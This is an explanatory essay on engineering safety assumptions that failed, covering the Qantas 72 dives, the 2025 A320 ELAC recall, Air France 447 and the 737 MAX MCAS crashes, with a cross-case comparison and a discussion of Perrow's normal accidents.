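Engineers cannot seal off a flight control computer to contain a failure, as Boeing did with a steel box around the 787's battery, because the computer has to move the aircraft's control surfaces. They depend on it to reject false data before using it. In October 2008 a single faulty data source put Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, into two sudden dives that injured at least 119 people. Airbus had believed that no single faulty source could make the A330 dive. In October 2025 an Airbus A320 flown by JetBlue also pitched down without a pilot's command, and Airbus recalled about 6,000 aircraft.

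### Fly-by-wire and its protections

In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to a computer. The computer combines the signal with measurements such as speed and altitude, calculates how far each control surface should move, and commands the hydraulic actuators that move it. The A320, certified in 1988, was the first civil aircraft with a full-authority system of this kind, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on Qantas 72.

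Fly-by-wire lets designers build in limits, which Airbus calls protections. One applies to the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point, beyond which the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls. If the measured angle on an A330 passes a set limit, the computers lower the nose, even if the pilot is pulling back on the stick.

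The protection can overrule pilots to stop them from stalling the aircraft, so if the measured angle is wrong, it can also overrule pilots who are flying correctly. The computers therefore turn off some protections when they detect certain faults. Airbus calls the full set of control rules *normal law* and the reduced set *alternate law*.

### Three readings of one angle

The A330 has three air data units, each with its own angle-of-attack sensor. Each of the aircraft's three primary flight control computers checks all three readings 25 times a second. If one reading differs too much from the median (the middle value) for more than a second, the computer rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

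For most measurements the computers use the median, which a single false value can hardly affect. The median is less reliable for angle of attack because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both sensors on the right can be wrong by the same amount, which makes the median wrong too. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2. The first row below is an invented example, and the second uses values from Airbus's reconstruction of Qantas 72, assuming that sensor 3 agreed with sensor 2.

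| Situation | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Median | Average of 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying slightly sideways, true angle 3° | 2° | 4° | 4° | 4° | 3° |
| False spike from unit 1, true angle 2.3° | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | About 26° |

To protect the average against spikes, Airbus limited how quickly it could change and programmed the computers to hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds whenever sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median. Airbus considered this the longest time the aircraft could safely use an old value while manoeuvring. After the 1.2 seconds, each computer took one new average without comparing it with the third reading or limiting the size of the change.

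This handled a single spike, a steady drift or a permanent jump. It failed if a second spike was present at the moment the hold ended. Airbus later ran simulations to find the timing that would reproduce the first dive:

1. **0 seconds.** The reading from unit 1 jumps. The computer holds the last good value, 2.3°, and starts the one-second check that could reject the unit.
2. **Before 1 second.** The spike ends, so the computer does not reject unit 1.
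3. **1.2 seconds.** The hold ends during a second spike, when unit 1 is giving 50.6°. The computer averages this with 2.3° from unit 2 and gets about 26°.
4. **1.2 to 1.6 seconds.** The spike continues, and so does the false average. The computer commands the nose down.
5. **After 1.6 seconds.** The spike ends, but the limit on sudden changes now slows the return to the correct value.

The nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds. The stall protection contributed 4 degrees of elevator movement, and a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed contributed another 6 degrees.

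### The two dives

On 7 October 2008, Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. At 12:40 p.m. unit 1 began to send false values. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots got brief warnings of both a stall and excessive speed. The speed and altitude on the captain's display were fluctuating, so he flew by the other instruments. None of the messages indicated a problem with the flight controls.

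Two minutes later the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below level. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before he returned it to its original height. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling, including many of the 60 or more passengers seated with their belts undone. Less than three minutes after the first dive, the aircraft dived again and lost 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first dive. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

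The backup computers could not prevent the second dive. After the first dive, computer 1 had lost control of the elevators because its two internal channels, which read the sensors at slightly different times, had disagreed. Computer 2 took over but ran the same algorithm on the same data. During the second dive, further disagreements switched the aircraft to alternate law, which removed the stall protection and made the dive milder.

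### How the flaw got into the design

Airbus originally used the A320's algorithm, which did not hold old values, on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. On a test flight in December 1991, both sensors on one side of an A340 temporarily gave wrong readings, and the computers rejected the sensor that was correct. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to fix this, and the new version included the 1.2-second hold.

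Airbus repeated its simulations, tests and safety assessment after the change. In the assessment, it considered a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract and classified it as hazardous. But it found only one way this could happen, which was if two units sent false data at the same time, and calculated that this would occur less than once in a billion flight hours. It had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them.

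Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience very few occurred on any one flight. The manufacturer of the air data units had supplied a list of the ways they could fail, but it did not include repeated spikes that the unit marked as valid. Airbus told the ATSB that testing every combination of inputs was impractical. That is true, but the 1.2-second interval was part of the software. An engineer could have found the flaw by asking what would happen if a reading was false at the end of that interval, without knowing why a unit might produce two spikes.

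Qantas 72 was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Regulators allowed a hazardous failure about once in 10 million hours, so the ATSB concluded that the flaw was within the limit. Airbus had set a stricter target of one in a billion hours. If the true rate had been that low, the chance of even one case in 28 million hours would have been under 3 percent, so Qantas 72 is some evidence against Airbus's calculation.

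The ATSB thought a worse outcome was very unlikely. Below 500 feet, the stall protection needed two seconds to take effect, and the computers would have rejected a spike that lasted longer than one second. The other function worked only at high speed with the wheels and flaps retracted.

Airbus redesigned the algorithm after the accident. It also reviewed how the computers processed other measurements and found some weaknesses that applied only when one of the three units was already out of action.

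### Where the spikes came from

Many of the spikes arose because the unit's processor attached the value of one measurement to the label of another. The ATSB never established why. It judged several causes unlikely: software errors, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration, and electromagnetic interference, including signals from a naval communications station near Learmonth. It did not have enough evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle striking a chip was responsible.

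Investigators found only three occurrences of the fault in more than 128 million hours of the units' operation. Two involved the same unit on the same aircraft, in 2006 and on Flight 72. The third involved a different unit on another Qantas A330 in December 2008. The repetition suggests that a few units had a hardware weakness, which the ATSB thought likely. The manufacturer could not remove an unknown cause, so it improved the unit's ability to detect the fault.

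### JetBlue 1230 and the recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down while cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's account, reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). The French investigation bureau (BEA) reported in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The crew diverted to Tampa.

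Airbus's analysis pointed to the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The problem affected the ELAC B running software version L104. Earlier versions were not affected, according to AeroMorning.

Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) reported that the recall covered about 6,000 jets, more than half of the A320 family in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA ordered airlines to act immediately, and aircraft had to return to the previous software version, L103+, before carrying passengers again. On newer aircraft this meant undoing a recent update, which took a few hours at most, while some older aircraft needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation's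 *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. Within days, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

Regulators stopped thousands of aircraft after a 100-foot loss of altitude because they were worried about a larger elevator movement. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which updated the original order in July, warns that in the worst case the movement could overload the aircraft's structure. It also lets airlines install later approved versions of the computer instead of L103+.

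In a separate notice, EASA attributes the weakness to a software update. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) describes L104 as "supporting safety beyond standard", so Airbus apparently meant it to make the aircraft safer. An improvement had also introduced the A330's flaw. In a thread titled *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, engineers on a system-safety mailing list were astonished that a sound design had become worse. One of them cited a statement from Thales, which makes the ELAC, that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question.

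### Doubts about the radiation account

A high-energy particle can flip a binary digit in a computer's memory, which engineers call a single event upset. One flipped digit can turn a stored 2 (00000010) into 66 (01000010). Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes the usual defences. Some memory chips correct such errors automatically, and redundant computers can outvote the one that is wrong. Programmers can also keep three copies of each critical value. Daniels helped write software for the A380's landing gear that did this, with one copy stored in inverted form.

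Daniels suspects that L104 added a function whose results the other channels did not cross-check and whose data the software did not adequately protect. He calls this a guess because Airbus has not published the details. It would explain how a software change alone could make an aircraft vulnerable to radiation.

The Sun is a doubtful cause. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar-physics centre SIDC, says that no burst of solar protons was in progress on 30 October and that a cosmic ray from elsewhere is more likely. On 11 November, a powerful solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times normal while the affected aircraft were still flying with L104, but EASA's July directive describes only one event. That is weak evidence against a solar cause, because an upset might require a hit on one particular piece of data at the wrong moment.

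It is also uncertain whether radiation was involved. According to SIDC, Airbus tested several explanations on a simulator and ruled out everything except a particle strike. Elimination works only if the list of explanations is complete, as Airbus's assessment of the A330 had shown. The BEA's notice says the dive probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to another, and does not mention radiation. Three passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales emphasize this, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. They also allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot problem. But the BEA's account is compatible with a particle strike, because corrupted data could have caused the switch.

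The NTSB's investigation was still open in August 2026. Neither its account nor EASA's July directive mentions radiation. The NTSB's account lists the software's design only as a possible contributing factor, and the directive describes the computer's malfunction in similar terms.

The recall made sense despite these doubts. If L104 introduced the weakness, going back to L103+ removes it whether the particle came from the Sun or from deep space. A cosmic ray would strengthen the case for acting quickly, since airlines could not avoid the danger by watching for solar storms. The remedy would fail only if the cause lay outside L104, so the NTSB's findings still matter.

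### The 737 MAX navigation fault

A software fault in the Boeing 737 MAX raised a different concern in 2026 because it could switch off an automatic function when pilots were busy. The function, vertical navigation, follows the altitudes in a programmed flight plan. It could disengage if pilots flew a precision approach on autopilot and changed the flight plan, then abandoned the landing. The autopilot would keep working with a simpler form of pitch control, but the pilots would have more to do on their next approach.

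An airline told Boeing in November 2024 about a fault in versions 14 and 14.1 of the 737 Max's flight management computer software, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*. Boeing decided in February 2025 that the fault was not a safety issue, but opened a formal safety review after receiving more information from operators in 2026. Southwest and United refused to accept new aircraft with those versions, and Boeing at first expected a permanent fix only in 2028. In September the FAA said it would convene a review board.

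Johnsson (2026) reported in *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard* that by 2 October the FAA had found that the fault was not a safety hazard, which cleared the way for it to certify the MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*, the agency reasoned that pilots keep full control and that the cockpit indications are "clear and unambiguous".

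The finding is plausible, since the autopilot stays on and airlines train all their pilots to land without vertical navigation. But it depends on the assumption that crews will notice the change and cope with it close to the ground. An airline source asked CBS News, "How busy do you want your crew to be?" Boeing had made a much more demanding assumption about pilots before the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

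## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX: pilots expected to correct the failure

When the FAA found in 2026 that the 737's navigation software fault was not a safety hazard, it relied partly on pilots noticing the change and coping with it. Manufacturers also rely on pilots when they decide how serious a failure is. Airbus expected A330 crews to handle a sudden loss of airspeed readings, and Boeing expected 737 MAX crews to handle an automatic function that pushed the nose down by mistake. The crews of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019 did not respond as the manufacturers had assumed, and 574 people died in the three crashes.

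### How an assumed response lowers the classification

A failure's classification depends on its worst effect, which often depends on what the pilots do. Suppose a flight control function pushes the nose down whenever its only sensor gives a falsely high reading, and this happens once in a million flight hours.

| What the analyst assumes about the crew | Classification | Maximum rate per flight hour | Is one sensor enough? |
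|---|---|---|---|
| They correct it within seconds | Major | 1 in 100,000 | Yes, with a factor of ten to spare |
| They struggle and correct it late | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | No, it fails ten times too often |
| They lose control | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | No, because no single failure may have this effect, however rare |

The equipment is the same in every row. If the analyst ranks the failure as major, the manufacturer can keep the single sensor and usually needs only a less detailed analysis. With a higher ranking, the manufacturer would have to add a second sensor or weaken the function.

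The major ranking also implies that at least 999 crews in 1,000 will respond correctly to a false reading. If one in 1,000 loses control, this fault causes a crash once in a billion hours, which is the most that regulators allow. By the same calculation as for failure-free testing, confirming this reliability with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 simulator trials without a loss of control. Manufacturers do not normally run trials on that scale, so most of the confidence has to come from training and procedures.

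### Air France 447 and the frozen speed sensors

On the night of 1 June 2009, Flight 447, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. Airliners measure their speed with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes and made the readings fall. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight control computers switched to alternate law, a mode without stall protection.

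The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed past 37,500 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board. The BEA's simulation indicated that if the co-pilot had not touched the controls in the first moments, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, with little change in pitch or height.

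Airbus had classified a sudden drop in several airspeed readings as major, because crews would be trained in a procedure for it. Crews were supposed to switch off the automatic systems and set a known nose angle and engine thrust from memory, which keeps the aircraft at a safe speed even if they can't read the airspeed. They could then look up more exact settings.

The BEA set out the conditions crews would need to correct the failure reliably. The signs of the problem would have to be obvious, and the cockpit displays would have to point quickly to the right procedure. Crews would have to know the first actions by reflex, and nothing else in the cockpit should suggest a different response.

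On Flight 447, the most obvious sign of the failure was the autopilot disconnecting, which can happen for many reasons. The computers had detected the inconsistent speeds, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and one message gave a maximum speed without a minimum. The pilots had practised a loss of airspeed readings a few months earlier, but in that exercise no failure messages appeared on the screen. They noticed that the speed readings were wrong, but neither called for the procedure.

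### What earlier crews had done

Between February 2005 and March 2009, airlines told Airbus about 16 incidents, nine of them in 2008, in which ice or water had probably blocked at least two probes on an A330 or A340 in cruise. The BEA studied 13 events of this kind and found no sign that any of the crews had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, including the actions they were supposed to know by heart. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. In interviews and reports, some pilots said they had struggled to choose a procedure because there were so many warnings, and others had not seen the point of using this one.

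All 13 aircraft nevertheless stayed within safe limits. Apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude changed by no more than about 1,000 feet. These outcomes made the "major" classification look right, but the reason for it was wrong, because the flights had ended safely without the procedure meant to protect them.

A clearer warning came in November 2003, when ice blocked at least two probes on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the controls allowed. The stall warning sounded several times, and the crew reacted by pushing the nose down hard. The aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its original height, but over four minutes the forces on the people inside ranged from nearly twice their normal weight to slightly less than zero.

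Airbus reviewed each of the 16 incidents, concluded that the systems had worked as designed and kept the classification. Because the failure was classified only as major, Airbus did not have to report the incidents to the regulator. After two such incidents, the airline Air Caraïbes decided to fit a newer type of probe to its A330s and wrote to the French authorities, who asked EASA whether it would make the change compulsory. On 30 March 2009, two months before the crash, EASA answered that the classification remained major and that the situation did not justify compulsory replacement. At the end of August, it ordered airlines to remove the type of probe fitted to Flight 447.

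The BEA concluded that because a procedure existed, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had considered the risk under control as long as no aircraft strayed far from its flight path. They had worked on making the probes freeze less often but had not analysed why crews kept failing to use the procedure.

The false assumption explains only part of the accident. The BEA thought other crews could also have been surprised at first and failed to react to the first stall warning, but found it much harder to explain why the pilot kept pulling the nose up. The design of the stall warning may have made recovery harder. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could make the readings valid again and restart the warning. The pilot seems to have pulled up in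 response at least twice.

### How MCAS became more powerful

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. At high angles of attack, the engines and their housings tended to push the nose further up. To counteract this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle as regulators required in manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely fly.

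Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low speeds. Slower air produces less force on the tail, so the stabilizer had to move further to have the same effect.

| | Early design | After the change in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions covered | High speed | High and low speed |
| Trigger | High angle of attack and high g-force | High angle of attack |
| Largest stabilizer movement per activation | 0.6° | 2.5° |
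| Classification in normal flight | Major | Major |

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing assessed the more powerful version of MCAS in a simulator and found no reason to change its classification.

MCAS could also activate repeatedly. Pilots adjust, or trim, the stabilizer with switches on the control wheel. If they used the switches to bring the nose back up and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS activated again five seconds later. Boeing expected pilots to trim against an unwanted movement, but unless they reversed it fully each time, the nose-down movements could add up. For example, if a pilot reversed 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabilizer would move one degree further nose-down in every cycle, and after four cycles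 it would be close to its limit of a little under five degrees.

### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing based the classification on three conclusions about pilots. They would notice an unwanted activation from the turning trim wheel, the heavier controls or the change in flight path. They could return to level flight by pulling on the control column or trimming. If the nose-down movements continued, they would recognise a *runaway stabilizer*, a failure in which the stabilizer moves without a command. The procedure for a runaway stabilizer is to flip two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor, and turn the trim wheel by hand.

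To test this, Boeing's engineers moved the stabilizer in the simulator as MCAS would have moved it. But they did not simulate the false sensor reading that could activate MCAS, and on a real flight the same reading set off other alarms.

| What the pilots would notice | In Boeing's test | With a false sensor reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning, heavier controls, nose dropping | Yes | Yes |
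| Stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

Boeing told the NTSB that the tests were about how pilots respond to an unwanted activation, whatever its cause. That simplification was sensible only if the cause had no other effects in the cockpit. But the cause also set off the stick shaker, so pilots first had to work out whether they were close to a stall, whether to trust their speed readings and which checklist to use. The training exercise for the Air France pilots had similarly left out the messages.

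Boeing also had evidence that slow reactions could be fatal. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic. A 2018 company document gave the typical reaction time as about four seconds. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but this finding comes from Boeing's records.

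Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from older 737s to the MAX without paying for simulator training. It got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing reasoned that pilots did not need to know about MCAS because an unwanted activation would look like any other runaway stabilizer.

### Three crews and one procedure

Three crews are known to have faced this fault, and two of them crashed. On the evening of 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The stick shaker ran for the whole flight. After several MCAS activations, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once. He turned it off again, and the crew flew on to Jakarta using the trim wheel.

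The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft as Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots trimmed against it each time but never used the cutout switches. Their last few corrections were too small, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Indonesia's final report, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors. They included Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, the reliance on a single sensor and the lack of information about MCAS in the manuals. The investigators also found that a repair company had miscalibrated the sensor and that the previous crew had not fully reported their problems, and they criticised the communication between the two pilots of Flight 610.

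On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to flip the cutout switches and leave them there. According to the House Transportation Committee, an FAA risk analysis completed in December assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly but still predicted about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the design. The FAA let flights continue while Boeing worked on new software.

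Ethiopian Airlines had passed the new instructions to its pilots by 10 March 2019, when Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. The left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS activated twice. The crew discussed the cutout switches and used them about 35 seconds after the first activation, but the stabilizer was still tilted nose-down. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept the pilots from turning the trim wheel by hand.

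About two and a half minutes later, they apparently turned the electric trim back on. They trimmed nose-up twice, each time very briefly. Five seconds after that, MCAS activated again and the aircraft went into its final dive, killing all 157 people on board.

### Whether the procedure was enough

Boeing had reasonable grounds for expecting pilots to correct the failure. Pilots were supposed to know the runaway stabilizer procedure by heart, and the first Lion Air crew had used it to save their aircraft. Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions on all its models, and the NTSB agreed that these assumptions were consistent with the regulations and the FAA's guidance. An FAA flight-test guide stated that pilots will take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces.

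The Ethiopian crew also made mistakes. They left the thrust high, and they did not follow the FAA's advice that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve control forces before switching the trim off. In comments published in January 2023 on the Ethiopian investigation, the NTSB argued that a crew who properly followed the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft.

That may well be true, but it does not justify the classification. The failure could be ranked as major only if nearly every crew would respond correctly, and this crew lost the aircraft even though they had received the warning and reached for the right switches. Even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly, as the FAA assumed, the ranking would still be too low. If false readings occurred once in 100,000 hours, the highest rate allowed for a major failure, and one crew in 100 lost control, the fault would cause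 a crash once in 10 million hours. That is a hundred times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures.

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to have Boeing, and then the makers of all other large American airliners, reconsider every safety assessment in which they had assumed that the crew would respond quickly and correctly. The new assessments were to include all the alarms that a fault could set off. The board also wanted cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most when several alarms go off at once. It compared the MAX crews' difficulty with that of the crew of Air France 447. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the recommendations contained no analysis of the pilots' actions, so they neither cleared nor blamed the crews.

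The NTSB also recommended that the FAA develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had found no way to estimate how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design, and had called for better methods. In 2019, the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed but found that certification still did not require them.

### The redesigned MCAS

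Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash. The FAA allowed flights to resume in November 2020, after reviewing the accidents and Boeing's changes.

| Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|
| MCAS used one sensor | The computers compare both sensors and switch MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly on one false reading | It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high |
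| Its total effect could exceed what pilots could counter by pulling on the column | Pilots can always counter it with the column |
| On most aircraft, the alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors did not work | The alert works on every aircraft |
| The manual left MCAS out, and pilots needed no simulator training | The manual covers MCAS, and pilots train in a simulator before flying the MAX |

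The first three changes matter most because they make a false reading much less dangerous even if the pilots respond slowly. Training alone would have left the aircraft dependent on the same assumption, that pilots would correct the failure quickly.

A false sensor reading can still set off the stick shaker and the speed and altitude alerts. When European and Canadian regulators cleared the MAX in January 2021, they allowed crews to silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. EASA also got Boeing to agree to develop another source of angle-of-attack data, which could help the computers identify a faulty sensor.

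### New law and guidance on pilot response

In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require safety assessments based on realistic pilot response times for significant design changes. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before letting its staff approve a system's safety assessment. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that, like MCAS, move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

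The law also set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern alerting system that helps pilots distinguish urgent warnings from less important messages. The 737 lacks such a system, and the FAA had not yet certified the MAX 7 or MAX 10. Congress exempted both versions from the deadline that month. In return, it required Boeing to give the whole MAX family improved angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, with deadlines that depend on when the FAA certifies the MAX 10.

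A sensible argument for the exemption was that pilots who switch between versions of the 737 could make mistakes if the alerts worked differently. But the exemption also meant that the rule on confusing alarms did not apply to new versions of the aircraft that had prompted it.

The FAA's 2024 rule on system safety assessments applies more consistent criteria to flight controls, engines and other systems on new designs. Most of the detail about pilots is in the accompanying guidance. Analysts may still assume that pilots will respond correctly, but they should also consider late or wrong responses. Under this guidance, Boeing would have had to examine the ten-second reaction in its 2012 test as well as the typical four-second one.

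The guidance will work only if the tests are realistic. For MCAS, a realistic test would have fed the simulator a false sensor reading, so that pilots had to deal with every alarm it caused. The pilots should not know in advance which failure is coming, and some should be ordinary airline pilots, since test pilots are likely to react faster. Similar trials with crews who have just abandoned a landing would also be the best way to check the FAA's 2026 decision on the 737's navigation software.

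## What the cases share, and whether the errors could have been found in time

When Boeing tested how pilots would react to MCAS, it left out the alarms that a false sensor reading sets off. GS Yuasa had similarly tested the 787's battery without a ground wire. The table lists these two cases with the others.

| Case | Assumption | Main evidence for it | Earliest contrary sign | What exposed the error | Main remedy |
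|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1954 | A cabin this strong will not crack from fatigue | Strength tests, 18,000 pressurisations | None clear before the first crash | Two crashes, then a tank test | Better fatigue tests, measured stresses |
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | One fire cannot disable duplicate systems | Separate cable trays | Conduits close to the other system's trays | Cable fire | Fire barriers, a second means of shutdown |
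| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Operators will leave the emergency pumps running | Analyses that took this for granted | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Partial meltdown | Symptom-based procedures |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The shutdown button works from any state | Design calculations, none below half power | Leningrad, 1975 | Explosion | New control rods, more absorbers |
| Aloha 243, 1988 | Tear straps will turn a crack | Blade test, 150,000 pressurisations | Joints coming apart, early 1970s | Fuselage failure in flight | Replacement of ageing parts, limits on service life |
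| United 232, 1989 | One burst engine will not drain all three hydraulic systems | Separate pipe routes | L-1011 that lost three of four systems, 1981 | Crash | Shutoff valve |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | One faulty data source cannot cause a dive | Simulations, safety assessment | Same fault in the same unit, 2006 | Two dives | New algorithm |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Crews will follow the procedure for lost airspeed | A procedure, and flights that ended safely | TAM incident, 2003 | Crash | Different speed probes |
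| Fukushima, 2011 | The sea will not rise above about 6 metres | Historical records, 145 simulations | Government earthquake assessment, 2002 | Tsunami | Portable equipment, stress tests |
| 787 battery, 2013 | A failure stays within one cell | One nail test | Car battery research, by 2000 | Two battery failures | Steel enclosure |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Pilots will quickly correct MCAS | Simulator tests without the alarms | Ten-second reaction, 2012 | Two crashes | Two sensors, weaker MCAS |
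| JetBlue 1230, 2025 | A software update had made the computer safer | Not published | None published | Brief dive | Return to the earlier version |
| UPS 2976, 2025 | If one lug breaks, the other will hold | Boeing's analysis | Bent lug, 2002 | Crash | New bearings, more inspections |

Hamaoka is missing because the staff there knew that their earthquake data were misleading.

In 11 of the 13 cases, there were signs before the accident that contradicted the design assumption. Where the sign has a date, it preceded the accident by a median of about eight years. Many of the signs looked harmless or even reassuring. For example, the crew at Davis-Besse stopped their leak, and the pilots on 16 earlier flights with blocked speed probes landed safely.

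Four of the assumptions passed tests that left out something important. Besides the two omissions by Boeing and GS Yuasa, de Havilland overloaded its Comet section before testing it for fatigue, and Boeing tested a 737 section that was new and dry. Chernobyl is an exception because engineers' measurements revealed the flaw, but the designers failed to act on them. The A330's algorithm and the A320's software update are exceptions for a different reason, because Airbus introduced both flaws through changes it meant as improvements.

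The table can't show how often testing works, because an error that engineers catch before service never causes an accident. For example, Airbus caught a flaw in the A340's sensor software on a test flight in 1991, but the fix introduced the flaw behind the Qantas 72 accident.

### Remedies that do not depend on the cause

Some remedies correct the false belief. Soviet engineers redesigned the RBMK's control rods once they accepted that the old ones could raise the reactor's power, and after the Comet accidents, manufacturers measured stresses they had previously estimated. Other remedies would work even if nobody found out what had gone wrong.

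| Remedy | What can stay unknown | What engineers still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom-based procedures | Which pipe or valve is leaking | The instruments are right |
| FLEX | Which disaster cut the power | The portable pumps survive it |
| 787 enclosure | Why a cell short-circuits | It can contain the heat and pressure of eight failing cells |
| DC-10 shutoff valve | What cut the pipes in the tail | The damage is behind the valve |
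| Limit on an aircraft's service life | Where the cracks are | The test aircraft aged like real ones |

Each remedy still depends on an assumption, but usually a narrower one that engineers can check more easily. Such remedies are also quick. Boeing had an approved enclosure about three months after the grounding, while TEPCO spent the last years before the tsunami waiting for experts to agree about an earthquake.

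Their drawback is that the original failure can still happen, as it did when another 787 battery vented in 2014. Correcting a belief can remove the hazard altogether and help the designers of other aircraft or reactors, so it is worth doing even when a box or a valve has dealt with the immediate danger. The MCAS fix combines both approaches. Comparing two sensors protects the aircraft if one fails, whatever the cause, and the new training corrects what pilots believed about the system.

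### Are some accidents inevitable?

Perrow thought that the structure of some systems makes accidents inevitable, however good the people running them are. He called a system *complex* if its parts interact in ways that operators do not expect and cannot immediately see, and *tightly coupled* if one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack for anyone to step in. His *Normal Accidents* gives a dam as an example of tight coupling. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. A *Book Review* of Perrow's work explains that this gives their managers contradictory needs. Operators need to be able to act on their own because interactions are unpredictable, but tight coupling requires central control because each operator's actions affect everyone else's.

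Some arithmetic shows why he expected accidents. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts, and any given set of three has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of malfunctioning together and causing an accident. There are about 166 million such sets, so the plant would have an accident roughly every six years, but nobody could predict which three parts would cause it.

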